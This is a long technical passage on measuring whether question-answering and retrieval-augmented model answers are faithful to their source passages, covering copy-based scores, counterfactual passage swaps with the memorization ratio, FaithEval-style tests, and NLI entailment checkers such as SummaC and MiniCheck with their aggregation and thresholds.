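Using K-Precision as a faithfulness score assumes that the more an answer copies, the more faithful it is. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) had already tested this assumption on summaries in *FEQA*. They asked people to judge sentences from summarisation systems trained on one of two sets of news articles. In CNN/DM, from CNN and the Daily Mail, summaries stay close to the article's wording. In XSum, from the BBC, each summary is a single sentence that rewords the article. Two of the systems, PGC and BERTSum, had versions trained on each set. The researchers measured rewording as the share of a sentence's three-word sequences that didn't appear in the article, and left out sentences copied whole.

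| System and training data | New three-word sequences | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| PGC, CNN/DM | 13% | 70% |
| BERTSum, CNN/DM | 39% | 95% |
| PGC, XSum | 97% | 40% |
| BERTSum, XSum | 98% | 61% |

Both systems were much less faithful when they had learned to reword heavily, but rewording may not be the only cause. Maynez and colleagues found that the journalists' summaries in XSum were full of unsupported details, and systems trained on them could have learned to add such details themselves. Within CNN/DM, more rewording did not go with more errors. BERTSum reworded three times as much as PGC and made far fewer errors.

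Automatic scores were weak to begin with, and they became less useful as the wording moved away from the source. On CNN/DM, measures of word overlap between the summary sentence and the article had correlations of 12 to 16 with the human judgements. On XSum, where the wording is further from the article, the correlations ranged from -10 to 0, and none was reliably different from zero. A sentence can also be false when all its words come from the source. One system wrote that the world's oldest person had "died on March 5, 1898", which was her date of birth in the article. Every word of that sentence is in the source, so its K-Precision would be 1.00.

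*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of copying in question answering. Both depend on copied fragments, which are stretches of the answer that also occur in the passage. Copy coverage is the share of the answer's words that lie in such fragments, so it is close to K-Precision. Copy density adds up the squared lengths of the fragments and divides by the number of words in the answer, so it favours long quotations. Answer (b) is one fragment of five words, giving 25 / 5 = 5.0. Answer (e) breaks into "it was" and "opened in 1932", giving (4 + 9) / 6 = 2.2, and (d) gets 1.6. Density therefore separates (b) from its denial better than K-Precision does. But a one-word answer can't score above 1, so the correct "1932" ties with "1871" for the lowest score.

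In RAGTruth's question-answering data, Long and colleagues found that the models that copied more made fewer errors relative to the length of their answers. That comparison covers only six models, all from 2023, and a more capable model might both copy more and err less. Their prompting experiments are better evidence that copying itself helps, because the model stays the same while the prompt changes. They tested the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 on RAGTruth questions with several prompts. Its answers scored 59.6 with a baseline prompt on AlignScore, a trained model that rates whether a text supports a claim, and 92.9 with a prompt that made it select sentences from the passage and put them in order. A second trained model, MiniCheck, gave 56.4 and 75.5. Both checkers may give higher scores to answers that share words with the source, so the true gain could be smaller.

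The copied sentences also read less smoothly. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rose from 27.5 to 59.1. In a less strict method, the model revised a draft after comments on copying, relevance and fluency. This reached 90.0 on AlignScore with a perplexity of 22.6, so a model can get most of the benefit without pasting whole sentences together.

### Refusals, longer answers and newer models

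K-Precision makes an honest refusal look unfaithful, because "I don't know" shares few words with most passages. The paper that proposed K-Precision dealt with this by treating "I don't know." as an extra passage whenever the prompt allowed a refusal. With that change, a model that replied "I don't know." to every question would get a perfect score. GPT-3.5's score on Natural Questions rose from 81.5 to 96.3, but the model also refused 39% of the questions for which it had the right passage. Llama 2's score fell from 83.3 to 76.5, because it often explained its refusals in words that weren't in the passages.

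*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a test of longer answers in conversations, first uses a language model to detect refusals. A refusal scores 1 if the passages lack the answer and 0 if they contain it. An attempt to answer an unanswerable question scores 0, and all other answers get their ordinary score.

For those other answers, MTRAG replaces exact word matching with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. Each answer word is scored by its similarity to the closest match in the passage, so a synonym no longer counts as a miss. Katsis and colleagues had annotators rate answers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for faithfulness on a four-point scale, and report that this version of K-Precision correlates well with the ratings. A similar score reached only 23 in the 544-response experiment, less than half the figure for plain word counting. MTRAG's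 answers may run to 150 words, which leaves more room for rewording and could explain why embeddings are more useful there. However, a sentence on the same topic as the passage can score high without being supported by it. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, a summary about an architecture trust's list of best trees scored 83% against an article on the rare black poplar.

Tests of newer models include the embedding version only as one part of a combined score; the other parts compare the answer with a reference. In *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), this combined score is nearly the same for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (0.46) and IBM's much smaller Granite 4.0 Small (0.45). A language model judge that is also given the reference scores them 0.76 and 0.55, while one that checks only faithfulness gives 0.65 and 0.62. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets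 and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal on related data. Qwen3-235B gets 0.53 on the combined overlap score, while GLM-4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both get 0.63, but the judge with the reference rates Qwen3-235B highest, at 0.85 against 0.77 and 0.75. On faithfulness alone, the three are within 0.03 of one another. A current model can therefore still get a lower overlap score than others even when judges rate its answers highly, though the combined score doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the comparison with the passage.

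## Exact match when the passage has been altered

A model can match the reference answer from memory, so exact match is a better measure of faithfulness when the passage supports a different answer from the one in the model's memory. A tester can create this conflict by editing the passage to support a new answer, then asking the question again and checking which of the two answers the model gives.

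Suppose a model learned in training that the Halden Bridge opened in 1932. Given the original passage, it answers "1932" whether or not it uses the passage. The tester changes 1932 to 1941 and leaves the rest alone. A reply of "1941" almost certainly comes from the passage, while "1932" probably comes from memory, since the passage no longer contains it. The tester computes exact match twice, once against the original answer and once against the substitute.

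| Reply to the altered passage | EM with 1932 | EM with 1941 | Containment match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 1 | 0 | original |
| "1941" | 0 | 1 | substitute |
| "1871" | 0 | 0 | neither |
| "The bridge was opened in 1941." | 0 | 0 | substitute |
| "The passage gives 1941, but it opened in 1932." | 0 | 0 | both |

### Swapping the answers in a test set

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this design for Natural Questions and for NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. They proceeded in four steps:

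1. Select questions whose reference answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location.
2. Replace every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the same test set. In a passage about whom the United States fought in the First World War, "Germany" became "Taiwan".
3. Keep only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage.
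4. Ask these questions again with the altered passage, and count the exact matches with the original answer (*p*ₒ) and with the substitute (*p*ₛ).

The memorization ratio is then *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ), the share of original answers among the replies that match either the original or the substitute answer. If a model gives 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 30 other replies, its ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 29%.

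Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early language model, on Natural Questions. Its ratio was 29.5% on the questions it had trained on and 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in the training set. On the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version of T5 to at least 50% for the largest. The ratio also depended heavily on training. Adding altered passages to the training data lowered it from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions for FiD, which had learned to answer from several passages at once.

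### Replies that match neither answer

The ratio leaves out every reply that matches neither answer. A model with 2 original answers, 5 substitutes and 93 other replies also has a ratio of 29%, though it has failed on nearly every question, so the three counts are worth reporting next to the ratio. T5 seldom gave the substitute on more than half of the questions, and many of its remaining replies matched neither answer, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly before the swap.

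Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other replies. Eight gave the original or the substitute answer in a form that EM rejected. Three of these were versions of the original, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and five were versions of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Another five replies were different correct answers from the passage, seven were unrelated phrases from the passage, and 19 were not in the passage. In one of those 19 cases, the altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". The original answer was "The Crazy Chicken", so this reply came neither from the passage nor from a correct memory.

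### Whether the model knew the original answer

A low ratio can mean that the model follows the passage or that it had no memorized answer to give instead. The third step does not rule out the second possibility, because a model can answer the original question correctly just by reading the passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio does not separate these cases when the model may not know the original answer.

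Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, first tested 31 models without any conflicting text, then put a false statement before the question, such as one giving London as the capital of Poland. With the false statement present, the smaller models hardly ever gave the remembered answer to questions about who wrote a book. This doesn't show that they used the context well, because GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models had recalled none of the authors even without the false statement.

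The same check matters for newer models. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about news events and gave them passages containing a false answer. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 42.7% of questions about events from before its training data ended, and to 92.0% of questions about later events, which it could seldom answer on its own. The two sets of questions also differ in topic and difficulty, but a gap this large suggests that what the model already knows strongly affects how often it repeats the false answer.

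### Implausible passages

Automatic swaps can produce passages that few readers would believe. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, made 99,094 altered items by swapping names and other short answers. A random sample of 200 passed all their automatic checks, which test whether the new answer is present, the old one is gone, the text has changed and its length is reasonable. Yet in one of their examples, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox become "the Amritsar White Sox".

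A swap can also make a passage contradict itself. If the bridge passage mentioned a fiftieth anniversary in 1982, changing the opening date to 1941 would leave the anniversary still implying 1932. A model that answered "1932" might then have read the passage more carefully than one that answered "1941".

Longpre and colleagues checked their swaps by hand and judged 84% of the substitutes grammatical in the passage, compared with 98% of the original answers. When they looked for the answer themselves, they picked the expected one in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals. When they tried nonsensical swaps, such as a person's name in place of a date, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. Some of what the ratio counts as reliance on memory may therefore be a reasonable response to a bad passage.

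Models follow false evidence more often when it is more convincing. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their one-sentence false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models became more likely to follow it, by a median of 19 percentage points. Li and Zhou (2025), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, found that paraphrasing the false evidence makes models more likely to follow it than repeating it or adding details does. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the opposite findings of earlier studies to the quality of their evidence, because some used swapped names and others used fluent passages.

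Rewording the question can also change how often a model gives the remembered answer. In the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, rewording alone changed Qwen3-14B's rate of remembered answers by 95 points. A ratio from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about the model in general.

### FaithEval and later tests

Newer tests mostly use a language model to write or rewrite the passages, which makes them more coherent. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built about 4,900 items of three kinds:

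- **Counterfactual** (1,000 items): the passage supports a false answer to a school science question. One explains that wood is magnetic, and the question asks why a branch floats.
- **Inconsistent** (1,500 items): two documents support different answers, and the prompt tells the model to reply "conflict".
- **Unanswerable** (2,400 items): the passage is on the right topic but lacks the answer, and the prompt tells the model to reply "unknown".

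A response counts as correct if it mentions the expected answer, so the scoring is closer to containment match than to exact match. For the last two kinds, a looser version of the scoring also accepts other ways of saying "unknown" or "conflict". On the unanswerable items, the looser version changed the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than one point.

The study tested 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no passage. When it was given a counterfactual passage and told to use only that passage, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time, although people found the intended answer in 95% of a sample. Stronger models often did worse. In figures that Long and colleagues reproduce from the study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.5% and the 70B version scored 55.2%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9%, near the top.

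On the unanswerable items, the expected reply is "unknown", and a match with the original reference answer suggests that the model answered from memory. If a tester deletes the date from the bridge passage, a model that still replies "1932" matches that answer but is unfaithful to the passage. Phi-3-medium scored 75.8% with the original passages and 7.4% with the unanswerable ones, so it nearly always gave an answer when it should have replied "unknown".

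The models differed more on inconsistent passages. The Phi-3 models detected an average of 5.8% of the conflicts, and the GPT-4 models detected about 89%. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for conflicts lowered its accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85%.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 models, including several from 2026. For 791 questions, they had both an original passage and a counterfactual one, and a language model judge sorted the replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know". Here "correct" means the answer that the supplied passage supports. All 39 models did worse with the counterfactual passages. These are three of the results, in per cent:

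| Model | Correct, original passage | Correct, counterfactual passage | "I don't know", counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4 | 34.5 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5 | 42.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 89.6 | 54.2 | 4.1 |

The best of the 39 models scored only 54.2% with counterfactual passages, so newer models still have the problem. Zhang and colleagues also removed the key information from passages. Qwen3.6-27B still answered 27.9% of the questions without reasoning and 56.6% with it, averaged over their four test sets. Some of those answers matched the original reference answers, which the model had presumably memorized.

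A fall in accuracy is weaker evidence that a model answered from memory than a match with the original answer, because a model can also lose points by declining to answer or getting confused. *FIDES* (2026), which uses swapped answers from Natural Questions, nevertheless treats any fall as a failure of faithfulness. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced names in documents with fictitious ones and tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose to about half, then partly recovered when all the names were fictitious. The dip suggests a conflict with memory. Accuracy stayed below its original level even with every name replaced, so unfamiliar names alone make a document harder to use.

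### When a model disputes the passage

The last reply in the bridge table gives both dates and explains the disagreement, so it may be the most useful one for a reader. It is unfaithful, though, because it asserts a date that the altered passage doesn't support. EM groups it with the replies that match neither answer, while a rule like FaithEval's would give it a full score for mentioning 1941. A tester who cares about such replies needs a separate category for them and a person or model to read them.

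Many tests avoid the difficulty by allowing only a short answer. Lai and Huang prompt the model to output only the final answer, so it can follow the passage, reject it or decline to answer, but can't explain why. When a model shows its reasoning, the explanation can contradict the answer. In one case in *TokenMem* (2026), the model acknowledges the conflict but still gives the passage's answer.

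Researchers disagree about whether a model should follow a false passage. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, argue that a model should weigh its confidence in the passage against its confidence in what it knows. Lai and Huang score their test accordingly, keeping the true answer as the reference even when the passage supports a false one. A reply of "1941" would be correct in FaithEval and an error in *FutureBench*. *Thomson* (2026), which uses FaithEval with legal work in mind, includes only the inconsistent and unanswerable items, where this dispute doesn't arise.

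Neither following the passage nor relying on memory is right for every use. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that Argentina are football world champions and is given a passage saying that Spain won the 2026 final. It is hard for the model to distinguish a correct update from a planted falsehood, and it should follow the passage only in the first case. The altered-passage test measures only whether the model follows the passage.

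The prompt has a large effect on how often models give the false answer. Lai and Huang compared a prompt telling models to give the answer they believed with one telling them to check the passage but use it as the primary basis. For events before the end of the training data, the second prompt raised GPT-5.1's rate of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and gave priority to the model's own knowledge. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the second prompt had displaced, depending on the model. With true passages, accuracy under the third prompt stayed within one point of accuracy under the first.

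### Replacing the evidence altogether

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, also varied the prompt, but swapped the whole body of evidence instead of editing it. The evidence consisted of about 50 short facts from Wikidata, a public database, each linking two things by a relation, as in "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions. In one condition they received the facts for the question, and in another the facts for a different question. The strict prompt told them to use only the supplied facts, while the permissive prompt let them add their own knowledge. These are the token F1 scores:

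| Facts supplied | Permissive prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| For this question | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| For another question | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.299 (a different prompt) | 0.035 |

Under the permissive prompt, replacing the correct facts with wrong ones lowered F1 by 0.396. Losing the correct facts accounts for 0.328 of that fall, since the models scored only 0.299 with no facts at all. The remaining 0.068 could be due to the wrong facts stopping the models from using what they knew, but the condition without facts also used a third prompt, with an instruction to answer to the best of their knowledge. Canedo says in the introduction that the comparison isolates this suppression, but acknowledges in a later section that the change of prompt could explain part or all of the difference. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with the wrong facts than with none.

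The remaining F1 came mostly from the model's memory. With the wrong facts and the permissive prompt, F1 was 0.551 on questions the model could answer unaided and 0.006 on those it could not.

Canedo attributes the strict score of 0.005 to models declining to answer, which a model should do when it may use only the supplied facts and those facts are about something else. Declining is faithful but gets an F1 of 0. Unlike in the bridge example, the unrelated facts don't support a different answer, so there is no substitute answer to count.

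The "correct" facts were not always complete, either. Of the 117 questions whose answers could appear among the facts, only 92 had all their answers there. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the set included facts about Alexander von Humboldt and Jenson Button. A model could follow the strict prompt on that question and still score 0.

Canedo's first analysis compared a strict prompt with facts against a freer prompt without them, and the facts seemed to worsen answers to three- and four-step questions. When both conditions used the strict prompt, the facts improved answers to three-step questions by 0.268, and the result for four-step questions was inconclusive. Canedo retracted the original finding because the first comparison had changed the prompt along with the facts.

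A further experiment with four of the models kept the facts needed for the answer and replaced all the others with unrelated ones. F1 changed by only 0.003, even though the share of the models' cited facts that were in the supplied set fell slightly, from 0.914 to 0.888.

### When the scorer decides the result

In the table, F1 with the correct facts is about 0.05 lower under the strict prompt than under the permissive one. Canedo rejects the conclusion that strictness lowered the score, because the two prompts also produced answers in different formats. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", followed by the supporting facts. The permissive prompt set no format, so models usually replied in ordinary sentences.

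The scoring program first looked for the "Answer:" line. If it found none, a fallback rule tried to extract the answer from the free text. In the bridge example, the program would find "Answer: 1932" in the first step but would need the fallback for "The bridge was opened in 1932." The fallback found answers in 76 replies, all written under the permissive prompt.

The permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher than the strict one with the fallback on, but 0.039 lower with it off. Both differences were statistically significant, and both came from the same stored replies. Testing more questions wouldn't show which prompt is better, because one setting penalises sentences for their format and nobody had checked that the other scores both formats equally well. Canedo therefore doesn't report how much the strict instruction lowers the score. A fair comparison would need both prompts to ask for the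 same format, and a scorer tested on replies to each. The comparisons between correct and wrong facts don't have this problem, since each used the same prompt for both.

Results can still depend on the scorer when a language model is the judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true and counterfactual data. Kimi K3, the judge chosen for its agreement with human annotators, rated the counterfactual cases only 0.05 points lower than the true ones on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap was three to four times as large.

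## How an entailment check is run

An altered passage can show whether a model follows its evidence, but a tester has to prepare each one in advance. An entailment check, with the passage as premise and the answer as hypothesis, works on any answer and any passage. Most NLI models learned from pairs of single sentences, however, while real answers range from one word to several paragraphs and passages can run to pages. Evaluators therefore prepare the texts before scoring them and combine the scores afterwards:

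1. Turn the question and a short answer into a statement.
2. Split a long answer into sentences or claims.
3. Cut a long passage into pieces that the model can read.
4. Score every claim against every piece.
5. Combine the scores into one.
6. Apply a threshold to decide whether the answer counts as faithful.

Some checks skip steps. A one-word answer needs no splitting, and newer models can read a long passage whole.

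### Turning the answer into a statement

A passage can entail only a full statement, so a short answer such as "1932" must first be combined with its question. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained a language model, T5-3B, to merge the two into one sentence. For the bridge example, the result would be "The Halden Bridge was opened in 1932". Earlier systems used grammatical rules, which fail on oddly worded questions. For the question "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?", a rule-based system put the answer in place of "who", while the trained model correctly put it at the end.

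A second T5-3B model rewrote the passage sentence containing the answer so that it made sense on its own. In a passage about the television comedy *The Good Place*, it changed "The series" to "The series The Good Place". The premise was then a single sentence, like the premises in the NLI training data.

The same passage shows why the statement should include everything in the question. A question-answering system was asked who plays the bad guy in the series and correctly replied "Ted Danson". But the passage introduces Danson's character only as the designer of a heaven-like utopia, not as a villain, so the NLI model rejected the statement "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place". A check that only looked for the name in the passage would have accepted the answer.

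Chen and colleagues tested the method on the version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions. They used an NLI model trained without SQuAD data on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs from several kinds of writing. The model rejected 78.5% of the answers that a question-answering system proposed for the unanswerable questions. It accepted 82.5% of the reference answers to answerable questions.

Entailment scores can also help choose which questions a system should answer. In one experiment, a system that answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about had an average F1 of 81.6 over five test sets. Choosing the 20% by combining its confidence with an entailment score raised the average to 87.1. The improvement required an NLI model trained on extra pairs made from Natural Questions, since models trained only on standard NLI data did poorly by themselves. The extra pairs counted as entailed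 whenever the answer was correct, even if the passage didn't fully support it, so the model may have learned to judge correctness as well as support.

Chen and colleagues examined 300 cases in which the NLI model's verdict differed from the correctness label, and traced only 18 to the rewriting. In one, the question "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the wrong answer "Mike Pence" became "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which a passage could easily support. In another, the rewriting model left "The work" in a sentence instead of naming *The Art of War*, and the NLI model rejected the correct author. In a further 67 cases, as in the Ted Danson example, the answer was correct but the passage didn't fully support it. Rejecting such an answer is an error when predicting correctness, but it is the right verdict when testing faithfulness.

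### Splitting the answer and the passage

A model that checks a long answer all at once can miss an unsupported part. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the document. An NLI model gave an entailment score of 0.91 with the whole document as premise and the whole summary as hypothesis. When it compared the texts sentence by sentence, it scored the unsupported sentence no higher than 0.04 against any sentence of the document.

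They then tried pieces of different sizes on six sets of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

| Document | Summary | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
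|---|---|---|---|
| whole | whole | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| whole | sentences | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| sentences | whole | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| sentences | sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |

How finely to split the document depends on the entailment model. The model trained only on MNLI needed both the document and the summary split into sentences. The model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking data set, did slightly better when the document was left whole. Splitting only the document works badly with either model, because a single document sentence rarely contains everything in a summary.

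Cutting a passage into pieces can also separate facts that are needed together to support a claim. Suppose an answer to the bridge question adds that the ferry had run for 61 years when the bridge replaced it. The passage gives the bridge's opening year, 1932, in its first sentence and the ferry's starting year, 1871, in its second. Neither sentence supports the claim alone, so the evaluator needs a piece containing both.

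One sentence may make several claims, so an answer's sentences can be split further. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) compared checking each sentence whole with checking its two to four separate facts and passing the sentence only if every fact passed. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points, to 75.6%, and lowered their own best checker's by 1.4 points, to 73.3%. It also made checking two to four times as expensive, so they advise against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy.

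Splitting seems more useful when the text being checked has several sentences. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checker sold by their company that splits each claim into parts and gives them to several models. They compared it with one of those models reading the whole claim at once. Of 57 unsupported summaries of full-length news articles, the checker caught 33 and the single model caught 21. The checker was right about 15 summaries that the single model got wrong, and eight of those correct results depended on checking one sentence at a time.

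The product accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while the single model accepted 88%. In a sample of the product's errors on Wikipedia claims, it had often rejected a fair paraphrase or rejected a claim over a trivial missing detail. The product also differs from the single model in other ways, including a vote among its models, so splitting only partly explains either result.

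A careless split can lose the connection between two facts. Suppose that, according to the passage, the bridge opened in 1932 and King Haakon VII opened it again in 1950 after it was rebuilt. Splitting answer (d) into "The Halden Bridge was opened in 1932" and "King Haakon VII opened the Halden Bridge" would give two supported claims, although the passage doesn't support (d). Keeping the date in both claims avoids this.

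Pronouns also need care, since (d) starts with "It". Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite sentences to stand alone, which changed between 11% and 57% of them depending on the data set. This didn't improve accuracy, probably because the document was usually about the same subject, so the checkers could already resolve the pronouns. If a search component returned a passage about another bridge that opened in 1932, "It was opened in 1932" might pass when it shouldn't.

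### Combining the scores

Write *E*(*p*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) for the entailment score with piece *i* of the passage as premise and claim *j* as hypothesis. The usual calculation first finds the best support for each claim, then combines the *n* claims:

- support for claim *j*: *s*ⱼ = maxᵢ *E*(*p*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)
- score for the answer, by the minimum: min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)
- score for the answer, by the mean: (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

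The first line uses the maximum because one supporting piece is enough. Answer (d), "It was opened in 1932 by King Haakon VII", shows how the other two lines can give different results. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Piece of the passage | "The Halden Bridge was opened in 1932" | "King Haakon VII opened the Halden Bridge in 1932" |
|---|---|---|
| "The Halden Bridge was opened in 1932." | 0.98 | 0.06 |
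| "The Halden Bridge was designed by Ingrid Moe and replaced a ferry that had run since 1871." | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Best support | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The minimum is 0.06 and the mean is (0.98 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer fails if scored by the minimum and passes if scored by the mean. Only the minimum fits the strict definition of a faithful answer.

The gap between the mean and the minimum widens in longer answers, so a high mean can hide a serious error. If (d) made nine well-supported claims, each scoring 0.98, and then added the claim about the king, its mean would be 0.89 but its minimum would still be 0.06.

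But taking the minimum claim score penalises long answers for the checker's mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent. A faithful answer then passes 95% of the time if it has one claim, but only about 60% of the time if it has ten (0.95¹⁰). This could explain why the mean did better than the minimum when Laban and colleagues compared them on summaries, with balanced accuracies of 72.1% and 68.8%.

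The maximum has a similar weakness, because a long passage gives the checker more chances to give one piece a high score by mistake. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version of SummaC that uses all of a claim's scores. It counts how many document sentences fall into each of 50 score bands and multiplies each count by a weight learned from 10,000 artificial examples. Balanced accuracy rose to 74.4%, but a low score is harder to explain because it no longer depends on one best-matching sentence.

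### Choosing a threshold

With the minimum, an answer passes a threshold of 0.5 only if every claim scores above 0.5. With the mean, the same threshold is harder to interpret, because an average of 0.52 could come from one supported and one unsupported claim, as in (d), or from two doubtful claims that both score 0.52. An evaluator who wants a graded result can instead apply the threshold to each claim and report the share that pass, which for (d) is one out of two.

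Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test set, using human-labelled examples. Tang and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, because someone checking new material often has no labelled examples to tune on. They report that most checkers give scores near 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. The model card for Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, a later version of Tang and colleagues' checker, includes a typical pair of scores. Given a passage about students who gather in a library to study for final exams, the model scores "The students are preparing for an examination" at 0.984 and "The students are on vacation" at 0.011.

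### Which text is the premise

Token F1 stays the same if an evaluator swaps the two texts, but an entailment score can change completely. The table shows the correct verdicts for three of the bridge answers, with the answers and the reference rewritten as full statements.

| Premise | Hypothesis | What a pass means | (b) "opened in 1932" | (c) "1871" | (d) "1932 by King Haakon VII" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
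| passage | answer | the passage supports the answer | pass | fail | fail |
| answer | reference | the answer includes what the reference gives | pass | fail | pass |
| reference | answer | the answer adds nothing to the reference | pass | fail | fail |
| answer | passage | the answer includes everything in the passage | fail | fail | fail |

The first row is the test of faithfulness, and the second is a test of correctness. Like token recall, the second test allows extra detail, so (d) passes. Unlike token recall, it should reject "It was not opened in 1932", which has the right date but doesn't entail the reference.

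The direction of entailment also matters when an answer is vaguer or more specific than the reference. The passage supports "in the 1930s", so that answer is faithful, but it fails the correctness test because it doesn't entail "The Halden Bridge was opened in 1932". The answer "in May 1932" passes the correctness test but isn't faithful, because the passage doesn't mention May.

The last row shows the result of entering the passage and the answer in the wrong order. A short answer can't entail a whole passage, so nearly every answer would fail. A batch of very low scores is a reason to check the order of the inputs.

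### The main checkers and their training data

The first widely used checkers were encoders, which read a pair of texts and return a label or score without generating text. Chen and colleagues used an encoder called RoBERTa, and SummaC uses a smaller one with 60 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The choice of training data can matter as much as the size of the model. Laban and colleagues tried several large encoders in the simpler version of SummaC. Balanced accuracy was 66.6% when the encoder was trained on Bowman and colleagues' photo-caption data set, 70.9% when it was trained on MNLI, and 72.1% when it was trained on MNLI and VitaminC. Captions are short and describe a visible scene, so training on them prepares an encoder poorly for news articles.

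Honovich and colleagues' *TRUE* (2022) found that large NLI models work well across many kinds of text. A much larger checker was released with the paper, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters trained on about 1.7 million examples from a mixture of data sets. *mFACE* (2022) describes the T5-11B model in *TRUE*'s experiments as trained on ANLI, a set of difficult examples that people wrote to mislead NLI models. Those experimental results therefore may not apply to the released checker.

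Tang and colleagues argued that standard NLI data is too simple for checking what language models write, because one sentence may contain several facts and the evidence for each may be spread over several sentences. They made 14,000 artificial examples using two methods.

The first started with a claim, from which a language model listed the facts. It then wrote two sentences for each fact, so that the fact followed only from both together. For the claim that a ferry ran for 61 years, one sentence could give the year it started and the other the year it closed. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which supported the claim, and other documents that each left out one sentence and usually did not support it. To do well on these examples, a checker has to verify every fact, since a document on the right subject may lack a necessary detail.

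The second way started with real documents. GPT-4 summarised parts of them, and the researchers then removed sentences from the documents one at a time and had GPT-4 judge whether the summary still followed from the remaining text. This trained the checker on more natural text.

Tang and colleagues used these examples to train three checkers, all called MiniCheck. They also trained two of them, including the best, on 21,000 ANLI examples. They compared all three with older checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten data sets in which people had marked claims as supported or unsupported by a document. The costs below are per thousand claims, converted from the paper's totals for about 13,000 claims.

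| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, released with *TRUE* | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0 | $0.57 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 60 million | 371,000 | 67.9 | $0.07 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4 | $0.02 |
| MiniCheck, best version | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 | $0.02 |
| GPT-4 | not published | not published | 75.3 | $8.23 |

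The best MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost. The largest checker had the lowest score in the table, so size alone doesn't make a good checker. The clearest evidence that training data matters is another model in the paper, which had the same design and size as the best MiniCheck but was trained on the full ANLI training set of 163,000 examples. It scored 61.4%, 13 points lower.

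*A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) also found that artificial examples help, especially in small models. Replacing MNLI with an artificial training set improved the smallest T5 by 8.6% and the largest by 3.0% on the data sets from *TRUE*.

### What replaced them by 2025 and 2026

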